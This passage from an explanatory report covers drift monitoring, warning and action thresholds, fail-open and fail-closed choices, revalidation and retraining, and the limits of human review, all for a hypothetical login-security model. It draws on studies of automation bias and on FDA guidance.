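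One result is the false alarms on small batches described earlier. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 cases in ten score bands, the index passed 0.25 in 24% of runs although nothing had changed. With 500 cases and a real shift of 0.1, it passed 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. Potgieter and colleagues treat both results as evidence against the cut-offs. The second is weaker evidence, because under Lewis's own rule a shift of 0.1 calls only for an investigation.

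*On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) reports a million simulations at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 cases upwards, in which the index never reached 0.1 by chance. With ten equal bands, an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level would use a limit of about 16.9 divided by the number of cases. For the login model's 100,000 logins a day, that limit is 0.00017, almost 600 times lower than 0.1.

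That limit would be useless too, because moving just 300 of the 100,000 logins from one band to another would exceed it, and a change that small doesn't justify rebuilding a model.

The index also depends on how cases are divided into bands. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example in which ten bands each hold 10% of cases at baseline and later hold 5% and 15% alternately. The index is 0.275, high enough to call for a new model. If neighbouring bands are merged in pairs, each of the five new bands holds 20% of cases both at baseline and later, so the index is zero. They conclude that the index has "little statistical merit".

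Both papers propose that the operator first state how large a change is acceptable and then test whether the actual change is larger. Du Pisanie and Visagie measure the largest relative change in any band. In the earlier example, where the login model's riskiest band tripled but the index reached only 0.03, their measure would be 200%.

Potgieter and colleagues instead set a tolerance for each band in percentage points, which is easy to explain to executives. But under the formula they suggest, the tolerance shrinks as the number of cases grows. For the login model with ten equal bands, it would allow a shift of only about 66 logins in a band of 10,000, so trivial changes would again trigger alarms. The method also applies the same tolerance to every band and caps it at the size of the smallest band, so it works poorly when one band holds 90% of logins and another 1%.

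A security team can avoid most of this by putting an ordinary control limit on the daily number of logins in the riskiest band. That band normally holds 1,000 logins a day, so its limit would be about 1,095, and a rise to 3,000 would exceed it on the first day.

### Warning and action levels

With a single alarm threshold, the company must choose between reacting too often and reacting too late. Two thresholds ease this tradeoff. At the warning level, someone investigates while the model keeps running. At the action level, the operator must restrict the model or switch it off. Banks often call these levels amber and red.

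Potgieter and colleagues give each level its own error rate. One is the chance of rebuilding a model after a tolerable change, and the other is the chance of leaving a model alone after a serious one. The login model's company can use a simpler version, basing the warning level on how much change could occur by chance and the action level on how much change it can tolerate.

| Measure | Baseline | Warning level | Action level |
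|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 100 a day | Above 130 in a day or 762 in a week | Above 150 in a day |
| Planted attacks caught, out of 200 a week | 180 | Below 168 | Below 160 |

The action level for planted attacks matches the company's minimum detection rate of 80%. If the true rate fell to exactly 80%, the model would still detect 160 or more attacks in about half of the weekly tests. A company that wants to act before the rate falls below its minimum has to set the action level higher, perhaps at 165, and accept that it will sometimes restrict a model whose detection rate is still acceptable.

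### How much evidence is enough?

The levels make sense only if the sample is large enough to tell them apart. With 20 planted attacks a week instead of 200, three standard deviations below the 90% baseline would be 70%, and the model could fall below its 80% minimum without triggering even a warning. To fit three standard deviations between 90% and 80%, the company needs at least 81 planted attacks per test.

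The formula for control limits is also unreliable when counts are small. A branch with 500 logins a day has a wrong suspension every other day on average, and the formula gives a limit of 2.6 a day. Chance alone would produce three or more in a day about every ten weeks, instead of every 19 months. For such a branch, the company should add up several weeks of counts before it applies any limit.

Under the rule in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), an operator may automate an action only while recent audits show that its error rate is below a limit. Otherwise, people decide the cases. Stricter limits require many more audits. At 95% confidence, if the audits find no errors, an operator needs 149 audits for a limit of 2% and almost 3,000 for 0.1%.

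The company using the login model tolerates 20 missed attackers a day, or 0.02% of the logins the model allows. Showing by random audit that the model stays within this limit would require checking about 15,000 allowed logins and finding no attacks. Even a healthy model would fail this test most of the time, because it misses an average of 1.5 attacks in every 15,000 logins it allows.

In one of Deng's worked examples, based on real online payments, 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments found 85 frauds. The fraud rate was 1.3%, with an upper bound of 1.9%. Because the upper bound was below the 2% limit, the rule permitted automatic approval. It did not permit automatic blocking, which required that at most 5% of blocked payments be legitimate. Of three collections of real transactions, only one, from a blockchain, produced enough evidence for automatic blocking. The login model would fail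 the same test, since more than half of its suspensions are wrong. Deng chose the limits for illustration, so they are not a standard that operators have adopted.

Older audits are weaker evidence of today's error rate. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about today's rate unless the operator assumes a maximum speed at which it can change. When Deng allowed the error rate to rise each day by 2.5% of its limit, the share of online payments that qualified for automation fell from 84% to 5%.

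### Counts, rates and percentages

A limit can be absolute, such as 150 wrong suspensions a day, or relative, such as 40% above the baseline. A relative limit adapts to each model and group, but it can drift with the model. Suppose wrong suspensions creep up from 100 to 135 a day, the company revalidates the model, and 135 becomes the new baseline. The relative limit then rises from 140 to 189, even though nobody decided to tolerate more wrong suspensions. An absolute limit of 150 would stay the same when the baseline changed.

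An absolute count can cross its threshold just because the company has grown. If the company doubles in size and the login model's false positive rate stays at 0.1%, the model will make about 200 wrong suspensions a day. That would trigger an alarm set at 150, although the model works as well as before. The executives may still want to know that the harm has doubled, so the company should keep tracking the count as a measure of harm but use the false positive rate to judge the model.

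Percentages can also mislead when a limit is set on the detection rate. A fall from 90% to 80% is a relative decline of only 11%, but it doubles the number of attackers who get in. Stating the limit as missed attackers per day avoids this problem.

### Who may change a limit?

Different people should control the costs, the tolerances and the statistical limits. The executives who set the risk tolerance should also approve the $50 and $5,000 costs, because those costs can conflict with the tolerance. Under the cost rule, the model suspends anyone with a probability of attack above 1%, which could easily mean more than 150 wrong suspensions a day. If it does, either $50 understates the harm of a lockout or the limit of 150 is too strict. Engineers shouldn't settle that question by quietly moving the decision threshold.

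The warning level is a technical setting that an analyst who did not build the model can recalculate whenever the baseline changes. Every change to the decision threshold requires a recalculation. If the executives approved a lower decision threshold that they expected to cause 300 wrong suspensions a day, the old warning level of 130 would trigger an alarm every morning until someone raised it, and staff might start ignoring the alarms.

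When the thresholds are set matters as much as the rank of the people who set them. In Deng's method, the people responsible for the risk fix the limits and the assumed speed of change before they see any audit errors. In Deng's simulations, when the assumed speed was half the true one, the method approved unsafe automation in up to 61% of cases, compared with 4% when the assumption was right. Assuming one and a half times the true speed almost eliminated unsafe approvals, but it also cut the share of safe automation approved from 30% to 1%. A manager under pressure to automate who saw the errors first might therefore be tempted to assume a lower speed.

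US bank regulators let each bank set its thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) says that persistent deviations from a bank's own "established performance thresholds" may warrant adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model.

For the login model, a workable rule would let the security lead on duty tighten a limit at any hour but require the executives' written approval to loosen an action level. Nobody should be able to loosen an action level while its alarm is active, because that is when the people who want the model back in service have the most to gain from raising it.

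## What happens when a threshold is crossed, and what does revalidation involve?

When the login model crosses an action level, the security lead on duty has to limit what it can do, often before anyone knows the cause. This takes minutes, but restoring the model can take weeks because somebody first has to show that it works again.

### A graded response

Staff should first check that the measurement is correct. If a fault in the help-desk software recorded every complaint twice, a normal day's 80 complaints would appear as 160, above the limit of 107, even though nothing was wrong with the model. Phoning a few dozen suspended users would reveal the mistake within an hour or so.

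If the problem is real, the right remedy depends on its cause. Until someone finds the cause, the lead can take the mildest step that stops the harm.

| Step | What changes for the login model | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow its authority | It asks for a second proof of identity instead of suspending, only recommends suspensions, or loses its power over some accounts | The cause is unknown or affects only some users |
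| Return to an earlier version | Engineers reinstall the previous model or data file | A recent update caused the fault |
| Switch to the fallback | Every login from a new device needs a second proof | Nobody can trust the scores |
| Shut down | Only the password protects accounts | The fallback has failed too |

Letting the model only recommend suspensions sounds safe, but somebody would have to review 190 recommendations a day, and many teams couldn't keep up.

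Rolling back to an earlier version was the fastest of several repairs Cloudflare attempted in November 2025. A rollback wouldn't help a company whose staff had just moved to a new remote-access supplier, because the earlier version wouldn't recognize that supplier either.

All these steps limit what the model can do, which makes sense when it locks out too many people. When it misses attackers, the company needs more protection, such as also requiring a second proof of identity for logins with middling scores. A login model that catches only 60% of 100 daily attackers still stops 60 a day, and most of those would get in if someone switched it off without a fallback.

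Before engineers change anything, they should copy the model, its recent inputs and its logs, because reinstalling can erase the evidence. NIST advises organisations to preserve this material for forensic and legal review, to look for the root cause of every deactivation, and to set criteria for putting a system back into service. It also advises retiring components that can't meet those criteria.

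### Which steps can be automatic?

An automatic step makes sense when the measure arrives within minutes, waiting would do a lot of harm, and the step is mild and easy to undo. For the login model, that might lead to these rules:

| Breach | Immediate step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A data file is unreadable | Keep using the last good file | Automatic |
| More than 100 suspensions in an hour | Ask for a second proof instead of suspending | Automatic |
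| More than 150 wrong suspensions in a day | The same | Security lead on duty |
| Fewer than 160 of 200 planted attacks caught | Ask for a second proof at middling scores too | Security lead on duty |
| A large gap in error rates between groups | Depends on the cause | Head of security, with the analyst |
| A change in inputs alone | Investigate | Nobody needs to restrict the model yet |

An attacker could exploit a rule that automatically switches the model off after too many suspensions. Suppose the limit is 100 and someone tries 400 stolen passwords within an hour. The model would stop 100 of the first 111 attempts before being switched off, and the remaining 289 would succeed. Requiring a second proof of identity at that point, instead of switching the model off without a replacement, would stop most of those attempts. It would also spare innocent users from suspension if the earlier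 suspensions were mistakes.

### Failing open or failing closed

If a security model stops working and engineers can't immediately restore a good version, its operator has to either let everything through unchecked (failing open) or block everything (failing closed). Cloudflare has made that choice separately for each type of failure.

The cost rule and threshold for suspending a single login also apply when the model fails. Failing closed is cheaper only if more than about 1% of logins are hostile. The actual share is 0.1%, so the model should fail open. The three-hour failure described earlier would cost about $60,000 in successful attacks if the model failed open, and about $620,000 in lost work if it failed closed.

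For administrators' accounts, failing open is worse than failing closed. Suppose administrators log in 500 times a day, two of those logins are hostile, and each successful attack costs $50,000. Failing open for a day would cost $100,000, while failing closed would cost about $25,000. But the locked-out administrators may be the people who have to repair the model, so a few of them need an emergency way in. Before its outages, Cloudflare had restricted such access to a handful of people and a limited set of tools.

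Cloudflare's November outage included examples of both. Its Access product, which checks users' identities before they reach a company's internal applications, failed closed. Failed attempts ended at an error page, so nobody got in unchecked, but many people couldn't work. Its email filter lost a source of information about senders' reputations and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers from the weaker filter.

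The login model's average hostile share of 0.1% could be misleading during a failure. Attackers who learned that the model fails open might save their stolen passwords for the next outage, or try to cause one. If they raised the hostile share above 1%, failing closed would do less harm than failing open.

A good fallback makes the choice mostly unnecessary, as long as the fallback doesn't depend on the part that broke. Cloudflare's engineers moved two services to an earlier version of the company's proxy software, but that version had the same fault, with milder effects.

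### Revalidation, step by step

Revalidation tests a model without changing it. A company needs it after repairing the model and after a big change in its own business, though in the second case the existing model may still be fine.

1. Freeze one version, including its inputs and decision threshold, and write down the pass marks.
2. Gather recent logins, all later than the training data, in date order.
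3. Repeat the original tests, overall and for each group of users.
4. Test the version against current attack methods.
5. Run it alongside the old version on live logins without letting it act.
6. Ask someone who didn't build it to review the results.
7. Restore its powers in stages.
8. Record the results as the new baseline.

The pass marks should be stricter than the alarm thresholds. The login model's action level of 160 planted attacks caught out of 200 is too low for a pass mark. To be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 80%, the company needs the model to catch at least 170. A model with a true detection rate of 90% would almost always reach 170.

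Engineers shouldn't have access to the test data while they repair the model. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on updating medical AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends this separation and raises the question of what happens when a manufacturer uses the same test data repeatedly. Reuse can inflate the score. If engineers tried 20 versions on the same 200 planted attacks, and each version really caught 90%, the best of them would typically score about 94% by luck.

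The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original. Five updates that each lost two percentage points would take the login model's detection rate from 90% to 80%, although each version would be nearly as good as the one before.

An update can improve a model's average performance and still make it miss attacks it used to catch. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 planted attacks and the new one catches 182. The new version may have gained ten and lost eight that the old one caught. The share of cases that go from right to wrong after an update, here 4%, is called the negative flip rate. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that updates made detectors miss up to 3–6% of malware they had caught before, and that this could happen even when average performance improved.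 Penalising such changes during training cut them by up to half. For the login model, someone should examine each of the eight newly missed attacks before release, because attackers may still be using those methods.

In shadow mode, the new version runs on live login traffic but can't act, so it doesn't lock anyone out. Suppose each version would suspend 190 accounts a day, and they agree on 150 of them. To compare their error rates, staff need to find out whether suspension was correct only for the 80 accounts on which the versions disagree, 40 from each. Shadow mode can't show how attackers will respond once the new version starts blocking them.

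The reviewer needs enough authority to stop a release. If the company can't wait for the full review, it can limit the model's use in the meantime, as the Federal Reserve suggests to banks.

Restoring a model's authority in stages limits the damage from anything the tests missed. It also helps with the rush of requests that can follow an outage. After Cloudflare restored its bot model's file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard for about 50 minutes.

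### Why automatic retraining needs a check

Retraining produces a new model, which may be worse than the old one. If a company's software retrains the login model every night and releases the result automatically, a mistake in the labels can affect users by morning. Labels can be wrong by accident, as in the earlier example of contractors who never appeal their suspensions. An attacker could also corrupt them on purpose by persuading the help desk to reinstate stolen accounts, which would train the model to treat the attack as harmless.

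The other danger is that a retrained model may stop recognising older attacks. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes between retraining on a sliding window of recent data and retraining on the full history. A sliding window takes less computation but carries this risk. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers could exploit it by bringing back old malware, slightly modified or unchanged. Keeping the full history is expensive for an antivirus vendor, since one institute counts about 450,000 new malware samples a day.

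Rahman and colleagues instead mixed a selection of old files, some typical and some unusual, into each round of training. On Android apps, this came within 0.4% of the average accuracy of full retraining, with 50,000 training files rather than 680,000.

Retraining doesn't always make a model forget old attacks. *ADAPT* retrained malware detectors every month over a long period, then tested the final versions on apps from the first year. On one collection of apps, they did worse than earlier versions had, mostly or partly because they missed more malware. On another, the final neural network did better than its predecessors. A company can check for forgetting by keeping a fixed set of old attacks and testing every new version on it. Software can still do the retraining, as long as no new version goes live until it passes this test.

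### On a schedule or after an alarm?

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm, in 3,933 runs on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan records. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a fixed threshold, and the other used ADWIN, the adaptive-window method described earlier. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows average accuracy on the artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

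| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The schedule also performed best on the network-intrusion data, with 88% after sudden drift, compared with 78% for the error threshold and 62% for ADWIN. The alarms' small advantage under recurring drift could be due to chance.

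The error threshold did badly because false alarms used up most of its retrainings before the drift began. Dasari set it at 27%, when the normal error rate was about 24%. The alarm averaged only the last 200 cases, and chance alone moves such an average by about three points, so a healthy model would often have crossed the threshold. A better threshold might have narrowed the gap. ADWIN often missed gradual drift, but on a set of payment-fraud records that Dasari tried and left out of the main experiment, it used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

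Drift alarms performed better in malware studies. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that retraining only after detected drift worked about as well as retraining at every interval, and the August 2026 malware study described earlier recovered most of the lost accuracy with far fewer retrainings. Neither result contradicts Dasari's finding that false alarms are harmful when only a few retrainings are possible.

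When Dasari let models learn from every case as it arrived, the choice of policy hardly mattered. That experiment supplied the true answers immediately, which few security teams could do. A login model that changed after every login would also never be the version somebody had validated.

These experiments measured retraining, and a review takes less work. If an alarm leads to a few hours of investigation instead of an automatic retraining, a false alarm wastes little effort. The login model's company could therefore revalidate every quarter and after any action-level breach. It should leave enough time between scheduled updates to finish each one. In Dasari's simulations, half of the scheduled retrainings never happened when each took 520 steps and one was due every 500.

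### Changes approved in advance

Requiring full approval for every small update would leave a security model out of date. The FDA faces the same problem with medical AI, and lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application, provided they pass the agreed tests. If a change fails and the fault lies in the change, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the plan's three parts.

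In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan for this software, the manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if its detection rate stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained software can also predict instability in advance, the manufacturer needs a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan included no test for it.

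Few manufacturers used the scheme at first. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 had a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets on locked test data and do no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients. No patient could be in both the training and test sets.

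The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined at its first conformity assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

The executives responsible for the login model could approve such a plan once a year. It might let engineers retrain on newer data, correct the list of company networks, or move the decision threshold within a set range. New kinds of action or new groups of users would still need separate approval. Unlike most diseases, attackers adapt to defences, so the plan should require each test to include new attack methods as well as a fixed set.

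### A breach from alarm to restoration

Suppose the switch of remote-access supplier described earlier happens early one Monday. It affects 5,000 harmless logins a day and causes 100 extra wrong suspensions.

| Time | Step | Owner | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00 | Acknowledge the alarm | Security lead on duty | Someone is in charge within 15 minutes |
| 12:15 | Check the data feeds and phone 40 suspended users | Help desk and an engineer | It is clear whether wrong suspensions are heading above 150 a day |
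| 13:15 | Replace suspension with a second proof for everyone | Security lead on duty | Test logins confirm the change |
| 13:30 | Find the cause | Engineers | Correcting it in a replay of the morning's logins removes the excess |
| 16:00 | Resume suspensions, except for logins through the new supplier | Security lead on duty | Suspensions elsewhere are normal |
| Wednesday | Freeze a corrected version | Engineers | The pass marks are in writing |
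| Thursday to the next Wednesday | Test it and run it in shadow mode | Analyst from outside the engineering team | It meets every pass mark |
| Thursday and Friday | Review the results | Risk manager | Written approval |
| Third week, Monday to Thursday | Let it suspend accounts for 10% of users, then 50% | Head of security operations | Wrong suspensions stay within their limits |
| Friday | Restore full powers and record the new baseline | Product owner | The old baseline is on file too |

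By noon on Monday, when half of a normal day's logins are in, the model has suspended 146 accounts. The usual number by then is 95, and the limit is 124. Staff phone 40 of the suspended users and find that 28 are innocent. At the current pace of about 290 suspensions a day, this share suggests between 160 and 240 wrongful suspensions a day, so even the low estimate is above the action level. The lead restricts the model at 13:15, after about 60 extra lockouts.

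Engineers then notice that 51 of the 146 suspensions came from one foreign data centre, which the IT department recognises as the new supplier's. The help desk reinstates the wrongly suspended users. The fault is in the list of company networks, which the change plan allows engineers to correct, so nobody retrains the model.

The correction creates a new risk, because an attacker who steals a remote-access password will now look more like a member of staff. Testers therefore plant 100 attacks through the new supplier in addition to the usual 200. The corrected version has to catch at least 170 of the usual 200 and at least 87 of the 100 through the supplier. Catching 87 would show with 95% confidence that it catches more than 80% of such attacks. If it misses either target, the second proof stays in place while engineers try again and testers prepare new attacks.

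The false positive rate for the new supplier's logins also has to be below 0.15%. Three days of data would not be enough to show this. Even at the normal rate of 0.1%, three days would produce 15 errors in 15,000 logins, and the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.154%. After a week at the same rate, the upper estimate would fall to about 0.133%.

In the first stage of restoration, the new version is expected to wrongly suspend about 20 people over two days. If its error rate were twice as high, it would wrongly suspend about 40, so the head of security operations returns to the second proof if the count passes 33.

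The process takes 19 days, but the delay does little harm. About 100 people a day spend a few seconds on a second proof, whereas suspending them would cost $5,000 a day. The risk manager keeps the case open for another month because by then the company should know of about three quarters of the missed attacks it will ever discover from the first days after restoration.

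## When should people take over, and does human override work?

In the remote-access example, the security lead overrode the login model by restricting all of it, and the help desk overrode individual suspensions by reinstating users. Both stepped in after the model had acted, which is acceptable for a suspension, since it can be reversed, but would be too late for an action that nobody can undo. Human override also helps only if people recognise the model's mistakes, and in experiments they often don't.

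### Four forms of override

| Form | When it fits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The action is hard to undo and can wait | Wiping a laptop | An attack continues while the request waits |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | The action unfolds over minutes or hours | Resetting passwords one office at a time | The supervisor has to notice in time |
| Reversal afterwards | The action is urgent and easy to undo | Suspending an account | The harm lasts until someone notices |
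| A stop for the whole system | The same mistake keeps happening | Ending all automatic suspensions | The protection ends too, unless a fallback replaces it |

Someone with a stolen password may need only a few minutes to copy a mailbox, so an approval that takes 20 minutes would come too late. The login model can suspend the account before a person reviews the case, because a suspension takes effect at once and the help desk can undo it. Wiping a laptop is different because it may permanently destroy files. In such cases, the model can often cut the laptop off from the network immediately and leave a person to decide whether to wipe it.

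Supervision, which falls between approval and reversal, doesn't work well for individual cases. The login model suspends someone every seven or eight minutes on average. If checking a suspension takes 20 minutes, a lone supervisor will still be checking the first when the second arrives. The supervisor can still spot patterns, such as ten suspensions in one office within five minutes, and interrupt the model before it suspends the rest of the staff.

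A company can also move from one form of oversight to another. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked every alert from an AI assistant by hand. The framework sets the assistant's autonomy by how complex the incident is and how much the analysts trust the assistant. Trust seems a poor guide on its own, since people can come to trust a model that is often wrong. Measured error rates would be a better reason to drop the approval step.

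### How a model hands over doubtful cases

Rejection means that a person, not the model, decides a case when the model's confidence is too low. The login model's review band is a form of rejection.

Rejection ignores whether the person is any better at the case than the model. Learning to defer takes this into account. Engineers train the system on reviewers' past decisions as well as on the true answers, so that it can estimate both error rates for each kind of case. It hands over case *x* only when

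*e*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) > *e*<sub>person</sub>(*x*) + *c*

where *e* is the expected cost of a mistake and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose the model is unsure about logins from shared warehouse computers, and reviewers can't tell who is using those computers either. A rejection rule would send them all to reviewers, while a deferral rule would not. The difficulty is that the company needs many reviewed cases with known answers, and the estimates go out of date when reviewers leave or attackers change methods.

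McFadden and colleagues tested rejection in their Android malware experiments. Each month in the simpler version, the detector set aside the files it was least sure about. The table shows this version's area-under-time scores without retraining.

| Apps and traits | No rejection | 400 files rejected a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–23, Drebin traits | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 2021–23, compact traits | 0.44 | 0.51 |
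| 2014–18, Drebin traits | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 2014–18, compact traits | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the other version, the detector learned when to reject files. The penalty for rejecting a file it would have classified correctly was ten times the reward for classifying it. The reward for rejecting a file it would have misclassified was a tenth of the penalty for misclassifying it. Without a reward for rejection, it never rejected anything. On the 2021–23 apps with Drebin traits, learned rejection reached 0.67 while rejecting about 53 files a month. The simpler method had to reject 200 to reach 0.68. On the older apps the advantage disappeared, and both methods reached 0.61 with 200 to 240 files rejected.

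McFadden and colleagues used no human reviewers. The gains show that the detector could pick out files it was likely to get wrong, but a security team would see the full benefit only if its analysts judged those files correctly. Files that are hard for a detector may also be hard for analysts.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose 500 logins a day fall in the login model's review band and each takes 20 minutes to review. That is about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Covering weekends as well would take about 29 employees. Reviewing all 100,000 logins would take more than 4,000 analysts a day.

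Averages also don't show how long the queue gets at busy times. If half of the 500 logins arrive between eight and ten in the morning, 21 analysts working at that time can clear only about 126 of them by ten. A user whose login joins the queue at ten would wait about two hours. An attacker could lengthen the wait by flooding the band with doubtful logins, so the company needs a rule for the overflow, such as asking for a second proof of identity.

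The same arithmetic applies to shutting down the whole system. If the security lead turned off the login model and asked the 21 analysts to take over, they could review about one login in 200. The rest would need a fallback rule that runs without analysts.

Many security teams are already short-staffed. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 security alerts a day and cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep pace. Many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 alerts would occupy 125 analysts for an eight-hour day.

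### Do people catch the model's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

The best test on working security analysts is a trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups. One worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order, but with no mention of AI.

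Each analyst judged 25 real emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the collection these came from, so Bono added two false verdicts to every queue by marking one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious, each with a plausible justification. Analysts who saw the verdicts learned beforehand that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.

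| Email and the agent's verdict | Analyst's judgement | With verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The worrying result is in the last row, where seeing a harmless verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who let a malicious email through. The difference in the third row was not significant, and Bono concludes from this that analysts did not rubber-stamp the malicious verdicts. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so with groups of 50 to 60 people the true effect could easily be 20 points.

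The trial also provides good evidence that people and a model can do better together. Bono calculated what would happen if analysts reviewed only the emails the agent flagged. With the agent's actual accuracy on these emails, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, and F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.93. Most of the gain in speed came from skipping emails the agent had cleared. With a less accurate agent, F1 would still reach 0.77, but the detection rate would be 70%, compared with 79% without the agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the unflattering result in the last row makes the study more credible.

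Bono takes the results as a reason not to have analysts review cleared emails at all, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. Analysts could instead review a sample without seeing the agent's verdict. The group without the agent caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent supposedly cleared. It also called 35% of the harmless ones malicious, so somebody would have to check the reviewers' findings. These results are also a good reason to hide the login model's score from staff who audit allowed logins.

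### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice from AI, but not enough to rely on. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of task, while most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, an estimated 8% of the cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18% of the public's.

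Bono's analysts were professionals doing familiar work, and they still missed far more. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment with a similar result, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably led the radiologists to trust the rest. Reviewers would come to trust a login model in the same way after it had worked well for months.

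Reviewers can also trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged security recommendations and tended to disagree with those that came from an AI. Students who knew more about security agreed with the recommendations more often. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will tend to agree with the model, and new staff may need a different warning from experienced staff.

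### Can reviewers make things worse?

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a detection system whose alerts went to analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When the analysts could review every alert rather than only 12% of them, the false alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the detection rate also fell, from 97% to 89%, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks as false alarms.

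If similar reviewers checked all 190 of the login model's daily suspensions, they would reinstate about 95 of the 100 innocent users but also nine attackers. At $50 per lockout and $5,000 per attack, the company would save $4,750 a day and lose $45,000. Reviewers are worth using only when they have information that the model doesn't, for example because they have phoned the account's owner.

People are also poor judges of whether they have checked thoroughly enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A reviewer's confidence rating is therefore no substitute for checking the answer.

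### What should the reviewer see?

Models hand over the cases where their guesses are least reliable, so it isn't obvious that reviewers should see those guesses. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One kind of assistance raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, 61% still adopted its suggestion, and there was no significant gain over working alone.

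*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several displays on people who checked facts with an AI's help. Showing the AI's judgement led to over-reliance. Showing only the search results and the evidence it had gathered helped when the AI's judgement was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The face recognition experiments in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* had similar results. When the software gave a final match-or-no-match decision, people were more likely to answer "match", so they accepted more pairs of different people. A continuous similarity score did not cause the same strong shift.

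*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a login reviewer can easily check "this device has never logged in before", but not "the typing rhythm is unusual".

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation on simulated security alerts. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students judged four alerts with each kind.

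| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices tended to accept them uncritically. The difference between the last two rows was not significant. Rajhans's experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four types is better than none. At the company's assumed costs, the login model's review band disappears if reviewers are right only 90% of the time, so even 82% accuracy would be too low. Simulated alerts may be harder or easier than real logins, so the company has to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before it pays for 21 of them.

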